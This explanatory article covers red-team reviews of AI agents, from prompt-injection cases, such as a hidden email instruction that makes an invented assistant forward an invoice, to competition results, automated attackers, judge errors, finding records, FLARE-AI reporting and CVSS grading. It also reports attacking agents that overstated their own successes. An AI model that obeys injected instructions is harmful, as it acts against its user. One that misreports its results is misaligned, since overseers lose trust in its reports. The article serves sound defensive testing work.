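# Red-team review of AI agent systems: recording, fixing and tracking flaws, and publishing known limitations

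## What a red-team review of an agent is, and the stages a finding passes through

A red-team review of an AI agent is a planned attempt by testers to make the agent violate its stated policy, and it ends in a written set of findings. An agent system is a language model plus the software, tools, permissions and data that let it take actions such as reading files, running programs or sending mail. Developers need these reviews because an agent reads text written by strangers and acts with its user's authority. After the review, someone has to record each finding, judge how serious it is, fix the system, test the fix and tell users about any flaws that remain.

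Red teaming is much older than language models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government using the same colours, with red for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job. Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

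### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns text that is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a message for the user and no further tool request. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

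The model itself, then, only produces text. Things happen in the world because the harness runs what the text asks for.

A hypothetical email assistant can read its user's mailbox and send mail for them. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the model returns a request to open the inbox. The harness opens it and copies the messages into the prompt. The model then returns either a summary or another request, perhaps to send a reply.

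A chatbot's wrong answer usually causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, but an agent can act without the person. A practitioners' account of commercial agent reviews, which Mondaq published in 2026, attributes this difference to the combination of a model that selects the action, tools that carry it out, and standing access to accounts and data, which determines how much damage the agent can do. The final message to the user may not show any of this. For that reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, an agent reports that a flight is booked, and the check is whether the reservation exists in the database. The invented assistant could likewise return a good summary after mailing an invoice to a stranger.

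It might do so because of prompt injection, where an agent reads text in some material and follows it as if its user had written it. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. He warns security professionals against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison many of them find natural. In SQL injection, text that an attacker types into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever treating the input as an instruction. They can't apply the same fix to a language model, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word)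 from all the text so far, and nothing built into it separates instructions from data.

The agent loop makes this worse because the harness puts tool results into the same prompt as the user's request. In the invented case, an incoming message carries a hidden instruction to forward an invoice to an outside address. The harness copies the message into the prompt, the model returns a request to send the invoice, and the harness sends it. David C calls a model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged party can steer into using its privileges. He thinks the problem may never have a complete fix and advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the input can do whatever the tools can do.

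How much harm that does depends on the agent's tools. In tests described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted instructions in simulated emails and files. They could frequently get an agent to download and run an untrusted program, send out a user's files in bulk, or write phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent ran on a model from October 2024, so the results don't describe current products, but later models have shown the same weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) covers a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success shows that a working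 attack exists but is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary attacker would find one. The models also differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not uniformly safer.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

People use "flaw", "incident", "hazard" and "vulnerability" loosely, and published definitions disagree about which terms include which others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call a set of conditions that may lead to an incident a hazard, while security professionals call it a vulnerability. Flaw is the broadest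 term, because it requires neither a malicious person nor any harm so far.

The National Cyber Security Centre instead treats a flaw as one type of vulnerability, alongside features that attackers misuse and mistakes that users make. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) adopts this definition as a starting point.

The wider sense of "flaw" is more practical for agents. *To Err is AI* (2024) cites two entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI-related harms, in which lawyers filed court briefs citing case law that a language model had made up. There was no attacker, but the lawyers, their clients and the court were all harmed. A team that logged only vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit would have had nowhere to record the problem.

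In the invented example, the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's message is a flaw, because it allows a breach of the implied policy that only the user decides where the user's mail goes. A security engineer would call it a vulnerability. It leads to an incident when a real invoice reaches a real outsider, which has not happened while the testers use a test mailbox and made-up invoices. If the assistant instead mixed up two clients with the same surname and sent one of them the other's invoice, that would be an incident caused by a flaw, with no attacker involved.

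### How a review differs from a benchmark, an audit and a penetration test

A benchmark gives every system the same fixed tasks so that scores can be compared. Red-teamers adapt their attacks to what they see. CAISI measured how much this adaptation matters on the 2024 model. The strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model on one group of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

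An audit compares a system or an organisation with written criteria, such as whether access logs exist or whether a responsible person signed off the release. The invented assistant could satisfy every criterion and still forward the invoice if whoever wrote the criteria had not thought of hidden instructions.

A red-team review of an agent most closely resembles a conventional penetration test, in which testers try to gain unauthorised access to a defined computer or network. In the invoice case, the attacker doesn't need unauthorised access, because the assistant already has permission to read and send mail and the attacker only needs to influence how it uses that permission. Practitioners writing on Mondaq still liken agent reviews to full-scope penetration testing, but add that the agent itself may help the attacker. Majumdar and colleagues want the term "red teaming" to also cover design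 assumptions, governance and the people around the system, and they regard attacks on a finished model as a narrow version of the original idea.

The term "red-teaming" has no settled meaning. Participants at an AI testing workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods but has no established best practices. According to CSET, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and its results describe the system only at one time and under particular conditions. The exercise only measures, so any improvement in safety has to come from what the organisation does next. Majumdar and colleagues call a review merely performative unless someone tracks the issues, ranks them by risk, mitigates them and checks that the fixes have not created new problems.

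### The stages of a finding

Organisations divide this follow-up work in different ways. The division below has eight stages, with the invented email assistant as the case.

1. Found: a tester sends the hidden instruction to the assistant's test mailbox, and the assistant forwards the invoice in 12 of 40 runs.
2. Recorded: the tester writes the finding up with its evidence, including the trajectory (the full log of a run, with inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results), so that a colleague can repeat the attack.
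3. Graded: reviewers judge how much harm the flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it.
4. Assigned: one named person becomes responsible for getting it dealt with.
5. Fixed: engineers change the model, the harness or both. If the change makes the flaw rarer or less harmful without removing it, it is a mitigation.
6. Retested: testers send the original message again and the attack succeeds in 0 of 60 runs. They also try reworded versions, which succeed in 9 of 150.
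7. Closed or accepted: the 9 successes mean that nobody can honestly close the finding as removed. Either it goes back for more work or someone with the authority to do so accepts the residual risk, the risk that remains after the fix.
8. Published: the developer enters the remaining weakness in a known-limitation list, a dated and versioned statement of flaws and untested areas, so that customers can take it into account.

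A team that had stopped at 0 of 60 would have closed this finding in good faith. Accepting a risk is also a legitimate result. Majumdar and colleagues say an organisation does not have to address every risk its red team identifies, as long as it knows what those risks are.

### What sets agent flaws apart from ordinary bugs

Three facts about agents complicate every stage after the first. One is that the same input can lead to different behaviour on each run. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random according to probabilities the model assigns. Setting a control called temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, but the outputs still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests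 together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order can change the sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks, and in an agent one of those tokens may begin a tool call.

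One failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is secure. Across five hijacking tasks, CAISI found that attacks succeeded on average 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% of the time when the attacker had 25 attempts.

A flaw may lie in the model or in the harness, and the symptoms do not always show which. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in the product. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The API, which gives developers direct access to the same models, was not affected. In a blog note of the same title, Willison (2026)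 therefore attributes the problems to the harness rather than the models. The faults affected quality, not security, but the bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause.

The invented assistant has weaknesses in both its model and its harness. The model follows instructions in a stranger's message, and the harness allows mail to an address the user has never written to. Testers who examined only the model would miss the weakness in the harness. Codex CLI has a comparable gap. According to Bolin, its sandbox restricts file and network access only for the agent's own command tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

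The system also changes whenever someone updates either part. Anthropic's line about reply length showed no sign of harm in weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two successive versions of the model, and the company removed the line. Security results depend on the setup too, so the invented assistant's 0 of 60 applies only to the model version, instructions and tools that the testers used. A record that leaves those out is of little use after the next release. The system can even change without a release, because the outside servers that supply tools to an agent like Codex can alter the list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

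## How a review is scoped and carried out

Before starting work on the invented email assistant, the testers had to decide what it must never do, who the imagined attacker was and how long they would keep trying to break it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, puts this work first in its guide *AI security testing*. A team sets its objectives, studies the system and lists the threats to it before designing attacks.

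### Writing the scope

Testers can report a finding only if the agent broke a rule, so the scope starts with the policy under test. The policy has to be specific enough for a colleague to check against a log, such as "The assistant sends mail only to addresses its user has chosen." If it were "The assistant should handle mail safely," testers and engineers would argue afterwards about whether forwarding a newsletter broke it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the red-teaming company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, uses specific rules like the first. One of its agents is a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients and a written instruction never to look up anyone except the current user. The tester tries to get another patient's record from it.

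The next step is to define the threat model, meaning the attacker's assumed powers and goals. In the invented case, the attacker can send mail to the user and wants an invoice, but can't read the mailbox or see the assistant's instructions. Test organisers often grant attackers more than this. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, let contestants read the whole conversation before writing their attack and told them the exact tool call to aim for. Real attackers would have to find these things out. But contestants had only one turn, so they couldn't adjust a second message to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems fair given how much information contestants had, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

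The team also has to record exactly which build it attacked. OWASP asks for the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and for attacks to enter through the system's own interface so that its filters can stop them. It also advises testers to confirm that each control works in ordinary use before they attack it. If someone had left a mail filter off in the test copy of the assistant, the 12 successes in 40 runs might reflect only the missing filter.

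Testers' access determines what they can find. Testers who see only the chat window may never learn that the agent sent out an invoice, while those who can read the trajectories see every tool call. OWASP also recommends sending forged tool requests directly to the access-control layer, bypassing the model. If that layer blocks every request to email a stranger, the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, as it would if the rule existed only in the system prompt.

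The scope should state how many attempts attackers get, whether they may reword an attack after it fails, and how much time and how many tokens each attempt may use. The number of attempts matters because attackers are more likely to succeed with repeated tries, as CAISI found when it gave them 25. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) capped each attack at 600 seconds, 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

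Finally, the scope has to protect people outside the test, since an agent with working tools can email a stranger or delete a real file during a review. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave their target agents imitation tools for mail, files, databases and the web. These tools record each call and return a fixed answer without affecting any real system, but a fixed answer can't show how a real mail server would respond to a bad request. The invented team instead runs a working mail server with made-up invoices and an "outside" address that the testers own. The server can't deliver to any other address.

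### Untested areas as results

OWASP tells teams to set minimum coverage before they start, including which layers of the system they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. It names four layers for an agent: the model's reasoning, tool execution, the infrastructure (keys, gateways, logs) and the messages between agents. Because "coverage gaps are findings", the team also reports whatever it did not test.

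Readers assume that an area with no reported findings has no flaws. A team that never tested attachments and a team that tried a thousand malicious attachments without success would both list no findings about attachments. Readers can tell the two apart only if the report states what was tested. Setting the coverage in advance also stops testers from defining the scope afterwards as whatever they happened to test.

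For the invented assistant, the statement for the first review might look like this.

| Route into the assistant | Attempts | Invoice forwarded | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in the body of a message | 40 | 12 | Flaw found |
| Instruction inside an attachment | 0 | Unknown | Untested |
| Instruction in a calendar invitation | 0 | Unknown | Untested |
| Several messages that build on one another | 0 | Unknown | Untested |

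The last row is separate because an agent's resistance to one message doesn't predict its resistance to a series. OWASP warns that a constraint that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

### Hired testers and public competitions

A small team of hired testers can learn one system well. OWASP describes tailoring attacks as creative work that requires understanding the system and its business. For a car dealer's chatbot, for example, a harmful output might be a quoted price. Such a team can also trace an attack through several tools, which suits the invented assistant because the damage happens in the mail server, not in the reply. But a small team has limited ideas and time.

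Competitions bring in more people. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, considers them particularly useful for testing models that already resist known attacks, since a fixed benchmark would reveal few new flaws in such models. Gray Swan AI has run two large competitions on agents with support from government institutes and AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. Dziemian and colleagues report on the second, which CAISI also described.

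| | 2025 contest | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the main results |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| What counted as success | A policy violation | The harmful action and, in most scenarios, a final answer with no sign of it |

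In a direct attack, the contestant is the agent's user, while in an indirect attack, the contestant plants text in something the agent will read. In the 2025 contest, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions carried out through tools, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. Contestants got every model to violate its policy on every kind of behaviour they were asked to elicit.

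In the later contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and on Opus 4.5 in 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training affect its resistance to attacks more than its general ability does.

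The drop from 27.1% in 2025 to these lower figures doesn't show that agents became safer, because success required more in the later contest and the two papers use different denominators. The 2025 rates are successes per user session, which is probably why the overall rate is 12.7% when 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to about 3.4%. Dziemian and colleagues count every conversation with an agent as an attempt, including those the contestant never submitted for judging. Contestants submitted 67,634 attacks, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

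Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks in the 2025 contest had followed the same pattern, and models from the same developer had tended to share weaknesses. A review team can therefore learn a lot by reusing attacks that once beat a strong model. If a system withstands attacks collected from weak models, that is little evidence that it is secure. The transfer figures may be somewhat high, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Some attacks failed when rerun on the model they had first beaten.

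A large crowd of contestants searches for flaws less evenly than one might expect from the totals. Contestants chose their own models and scenarios, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. One contestant wrote all 63 attacks in a near-identical family that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the contest might have missed the weakness or found it much later. Contestants also attack environments that the organisers built, so a developer learns a good deal about the model but very little about its own harness.

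### Automated attackers

An automated attacker uses a language model instead of human contestants. The model writes an attack, the target agent runs, a judge decides whether the attack worked, and the model uses the result to write the next one. A team can run this loop after every release, which it could hardly do with 464 human contestants. The natural baseline for judging an automated attacker is fixed replay, in which testers send a stored set of attacks unchanged.

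CART, a system from Microsoft Research, rewrites stored cases based on earlier results. It must divide a limited number of tests between weaknesses already found and areas it has barely tried. For each risk category with *n* tests and *f* failures so far, it draws a random number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, and it tends to test the category with the highest draw. The average draw is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.58 for a category with 6 failures in 10 tests and 0.08 for one with no failures in 10. An untried category averages 0.5, but its draw can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so CART keeps trying unexplored areas without a separate rule for doing so.

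Zhang and colleagues report that fixed replay found almost no failures in tool-using agents, while CART found a substantial failure rate in every model they tried. Their most detailed figures come from a text-only experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the target. Across 49 pairings of attacker and judge, the target failed between 8.1% and 77.0% of CART's tests, compared with 0% to 5.5% of replay tests.

That gain is real, but CART's failure rate is bound to be higher than that of an even sample because CART deliberately concentrates its tests where it has already found failures. Zhang and colleagues say that the rate does not estimate how often failures happen in use. The "failures" also include made-up facts and excessive refusals. In the same family of test cases, most of the tests went to overconfidence and to errors that build on earlier errors, and prompt injection had a low failure rate. The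 choice of attacking model also mattered a great deal, with GPT-5.5 averaging 57.8% across the judges and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 12.7%. A company's automated review may therefore find little because the attacking model was weak.

Mao and colleagues object to storing only the text of successful attacks, as most such programs do. If that text fails after an update, a tester can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the text no longer fits. Before each attack, their program therefore records why the attack should work, what condition it needs, and what observation would prove that explanation wrong. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, one of them a successful attack, and only if (confirmations + 1)/(tests + 2) is at least 0.6. Three confirmations in four tests meet that threshold (0.67), but three in five do not (0.57).

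They tried the surviving explanations on new tasks in Claude Code and Codex, with three models in each and one attack per task. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, against 32.8% for the best of five rival search methods. Averaged across the same table, replaying the benchmarks' own published attacks unchanged succeeded about 37% of the time, which is better than any of the five rivals and cuts the gain to about 10 points. On one of the three benchmarks, a set of simulated business applications called DTap, replay slightly beat the new method. Replay takes little effort, and a team that skips it in favour of a more complex search program may find fewer flaws.

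*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the loop with one another, not with replay. Attacks eventually succeeded on 57.3% of tasks when a separate session of the model diagnosed each failed attack. The rate was 63.2% when the target's own session explained each failure and a separate attacker wrote the next attack. It was 46.2% when the target also had to write the next attack, partly because it often refused. A stranger who plants text in an email can't question the agent afterwards, so the scope should state that testers who use this method have that advantage.

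Automated attackers can run many attacks, repeat them, and try hundreds of variations on a weakness. They are less likely to find a kind of harm that is missing from the list of categories or that the judge can't detect.

### How the judge can err

At these volumes, a language model often decides whether an attack worked. The worst arrangement is to let the attacker grade its own attacks. *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (TechTalks, August 2026) reports on a study by Lasso Security, which sells automated attacks as a service (*Automated AI Red Teaming*, Lasso product page). In that study, Lasso's attacking agents claimed 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. They graded themselves as succeeding about 42% of the time, but the true rate was 25%.

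Separate judges disagree as well. Zhang and colleagues gave seven judge models the same stored prompts and the same replies from Kimi K2.6. Two found no failures, while another put the failure rate at 5.5%. Such differences can grow in an adaptive search, because each verdict influences what the attacker tries next. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the measured failure rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77.0% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. These were separate runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

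When six models reviewed 282 cases from one CART run, they mostly agreed with the original pass or fail verdicts, but less with the reasons and risk scores. But models can agree because they make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues recommend calibrated panels of judges or human review before anyone makes a broad safety claim.

The 2025 contest used automated judges and let contestants appeal to human experts. Appeals probably correct only wrongful rejections, since contestants have no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepts a failed attack.

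It's better to check facts where possible. In most of the later contest's scenarios, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the forbidden one, and a second judge scored only the wording of the final answer. Kang and colleagues relied on checking the simulated system's state after the attack. Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso, recommends planting a secret and searching the output for an exact match. In the invoice case, the testers own the outside address and can look in its inbox. But a search for the invoice file would miss a message in which the assistant typed out the amounts instead of attaching the document.

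### How much the harness changes the result

Lasso mainly studied the harness, the software around an agent's model. Its researchers built an attacking agent and changed only the harness, keeping the model, instructions, targets and single permitted tool the same. One version used deepagents, an open-source framework from LangChain, and the other used Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. They ran 20 missions five times with each combination of five models and two harnesses, for a total of 1,000 runs. Underhill (2026) writes in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* that the results show the harness can influence red-teaming performance as much as the model can.

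The details in TechTalks support a narrower claim. Averaged over all five models, the two harnesses scored almost the same, because large differences for individual models cancelled out. Kimi K2.6 won 22 of its 100 runs under deepagents, averaging 14.3 turns. Under the Claude SDK it won once and averaged a single turn, because a translation layer between Anthropic's message format and Kimi's broke the agent loop. This compatibility fault is little evidence about the design of either harness.

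Microsoft's Azure content filter blocked about 20 attacks that GPT-5.4 sent through deepagents on four missions, but none that it sent through the Claude SDK on the same missions, apparently because the two harnesses format their requests differently. A developer who tested the filter with only one harness would have misjudged how it performed with the other. Lasso has a commercial interest in the conclusion that every configuration needs its own test.

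Lasso also varied the attacker's harness, but developers mostly want to know about the harness of the agent under attack. Mao and colleagues' results are more useful for this, although comparing harnesses was not their main purpose. They replayed the same published attacks on the same 98 DTap tasks in Claude Code and Codex. With MiniMax M2.7 as the model, the attacks succeeded on 53.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 16.3% in Codex. With Kimi K2.6, they succeeded more often in Codex (58.2%) than in Claude Code (36.7%). Within Claude Code, the rate ranged only from 36.7% to 56.1% across the three models.

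Each task had only one attack, so small differences in these results deserve little weight, but the gap for MiniMax is 36 of 98 tasks. Neither harness was consistently safer. Sromin's advice to report the model and the framework version together follows from these results.

### What a finished review can support

The 12 forwarded invoices prove that the assistant has the flaw, but as CSET pointed out, no review can prove that a system has no flaws. When testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked, and where. In the later contest, nobody found a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. Readers can interpret that result because Dziemian and colleagues report how hard people tried. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the model, an average of about 320 per scenario, although they could divide their effort as they liked. They knew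 the exact action they had to cause, and they could win money. The model ran without its extended reasoning, and each attack had one turn. The result is therefore decent evidence that attacks in those 24 scenarios are hard for people of that skill under those conditions, but it doesn't show what would happen over several turns or with other tools.

Without such details, the statement "red-teaming found no way to make the assistant leak data" could describe three weeks of work by hundreds of people or one afternoon of work by an intern. The reviewers made no attempts using the assistant's attachments, so the review provides no evidence about them.

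## How a finding is recorded and graded

After the hypothetical email assistant forwards an invoice, the testers have to describe what happened well enough for someone who wasn't there to repeat the attack, judge it and fix the flaw. That person may be an engineer at another company who has never used the assistant. Most of the details they need are easy to record that day but hard to recover a month later.

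### What a usable record contains

The record starts with the policy that the agent broke, quoted exactly from the scope. Without that policy, the engineer can reply that the assistant is supposed to forward mail.

The record also gives the model version, the harness version and the access route. An engineer who doesn't know which model the testers attacked will try the current one, see nothing happen and close the finding. The model's name alone won't help much. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and reaches users through a website, an API and other companies' products. The harness version matters too, since Mao and colleagues saw the same attacks on the same model succeed three times as often in Claude Code as in Codex. The access route also matters, since an engineer who tried to reproduce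 the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 through the API would have found nothing wrong.

The assistant's tools and permissions determine how much harm the flaw can do. If the record leaves them out, the grader has to guess whether the assistant could reach one folder or ten years of mail.

Testers should store the input as a file, because pasting the visible text of a malicious email into a report loses any hidden content. They should also record the user's request, because "summarise this morning's mail" and "deal with this morning's mail" may lead to different results.

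Testers should keep the full log of every run, even when the attack seems to have failed, because the agent's final answer may not show what it did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades each run by the worst action in its log, from L0, where the agent did only what the user asked or refused the planted instruction, to L6, where it took a chain of increasingly harmful actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, this grading showed that a defence with a reported attack success rate of zero still let the agent act outside its proper scope.

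A finding needs to record the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, because "it works" can mean one success in one try or one in 500. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, an engineer who tries it once has a 70% chance of failing to reproduce it, and one who tries it five times still has a 17% chance.

Testers should describe the harm a flaw could cause separately from the harm that occurred in the test. Otherwise, a reader may dismiss a finding because, for example, the invoice used in the test was fake. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted separate ratings for harm to one person and harm to society. Flattery or subtle misinformation that looks trivial in one conversation can do serious damage across millions of conversations.

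The suspected cause helps the report reach the right team, but the report must label it as a guess, because an engineer who takes it for a fact may fix the wrong part. The same academics pointed out that people outside a company often can't know whether training data, user feedback or a system prompt caused a behaviour.

Finally, the record needs a way for the engineer to contact the reporter with questions, and a note on whether anyone has published the flaw or is about to. People who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they rely on this note to decide which reports to handle first. Of the forms in the study, only those from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which passes vulnerability reports between finders and vendors, collect this publication information.

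Here is the full record for the invented finding. All names and numbers in it are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy violated | "The assistant sends mail only to addresses its user has chosen." |
| Model and version | Model M, version 4.1, extended reasoning off |
| Harness version | Mail harness 2.3, system prompt revision 18 |
| Access route | The company's webmail page, test account |
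| Tools and permissions | Reads the whole mailbox; sends to any address without the user's approval |
| Input | Stored email file with a hidden instruction in the body, restricted to the review team; user's request: "Summarise this morning's mail" |
| Trajectory | Logs of all 40 runs, including the 28 in which no invoice left |
| Successes out of attempts | 12 of 40, same message each time, new session for each run |
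| Harm possible | An outsider could obtain any document in the mailbox. No real harm so far: test mailbox, made-up invoices |
| Suspected cause | Guess: the model follows text in a stranger's message, and the harness doesn't check the recipient |
| Reporter | Tester A, with contact address; found 11 May; not published |

### The FLARE-AI survey and reporting system

A review team can design its own template, but an outside researcher has to use whatever form the recipient offers. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems before designing FLARE-AI, their proposed shared system. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, academics, bug bounty platforms and incident databases. Some of the security researchers they consulted tried early prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found.

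The 12 systems differ enormously in length. These are seven of them, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI rewards programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
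| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports, while nine offer a route to public disclosure and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. A longer form doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. Longpre and colleagues count 19 kinds in MITRE's 53 fields and 21 in the 29 fields of a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body.

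Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the reporter's location, which affects which law applies. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Part of the reason is that, although recipients want detail, researchers warned that a long list of compulsory questions would discourage people from reporting at all.

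FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups by showing people only the questions that apply to them. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI stops the ordinary report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence can itself be a crime. The other two answers sort the case into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The invoice finding is a vulnerability, since an attacker could use it but no real invoice has leaked.

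Six fields are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters with more detail can fill in up to 30 fields.

The result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can interpret it. Software can convert the file into the layouts that vulnerability databases and coordinators already use. When the reporter names a model, FLARE-AI suggests which developer, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The reporter can also download the file and send it privately, in which case FLARE-AI's server stores nothing.

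Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the public demo of FLARE-AI on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. So far, it delivers reports only to the few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produces a list of suggested recipients and a file that reporters must send themselves. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

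The compulsory fields also capture too little about an agent. Someone could submit a valid report on the invoice flaw without the malicious email, the logs, the assistant's permissions or the number of attempts. Reproduction steps, session identifiers and statistics are optional. Even the sample report in the paper names the affected system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three access routes that developers had asked reporters to separate. It also gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", with no count. A review team would do best to attach its own full record.

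### How CVSS builds a score

Few teams can fix everything at once, so they have to grade the findings. Security teams usually do this with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which tests ways of grading add-on "skills" for agents, notes that companies already tie CVSS scores to tickets, repair deadlines and release rules.

Under version 4.0, an assessor answers 11 questions. Five cover the difficulty of the attack: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether special conditions must hold, what privileges the attacker needs, and what a user has to do. Three cover harm to the vulnerable system's confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions stay as they should) and availability. The last three cover the same harms to other systems that the attacker reaches through it.

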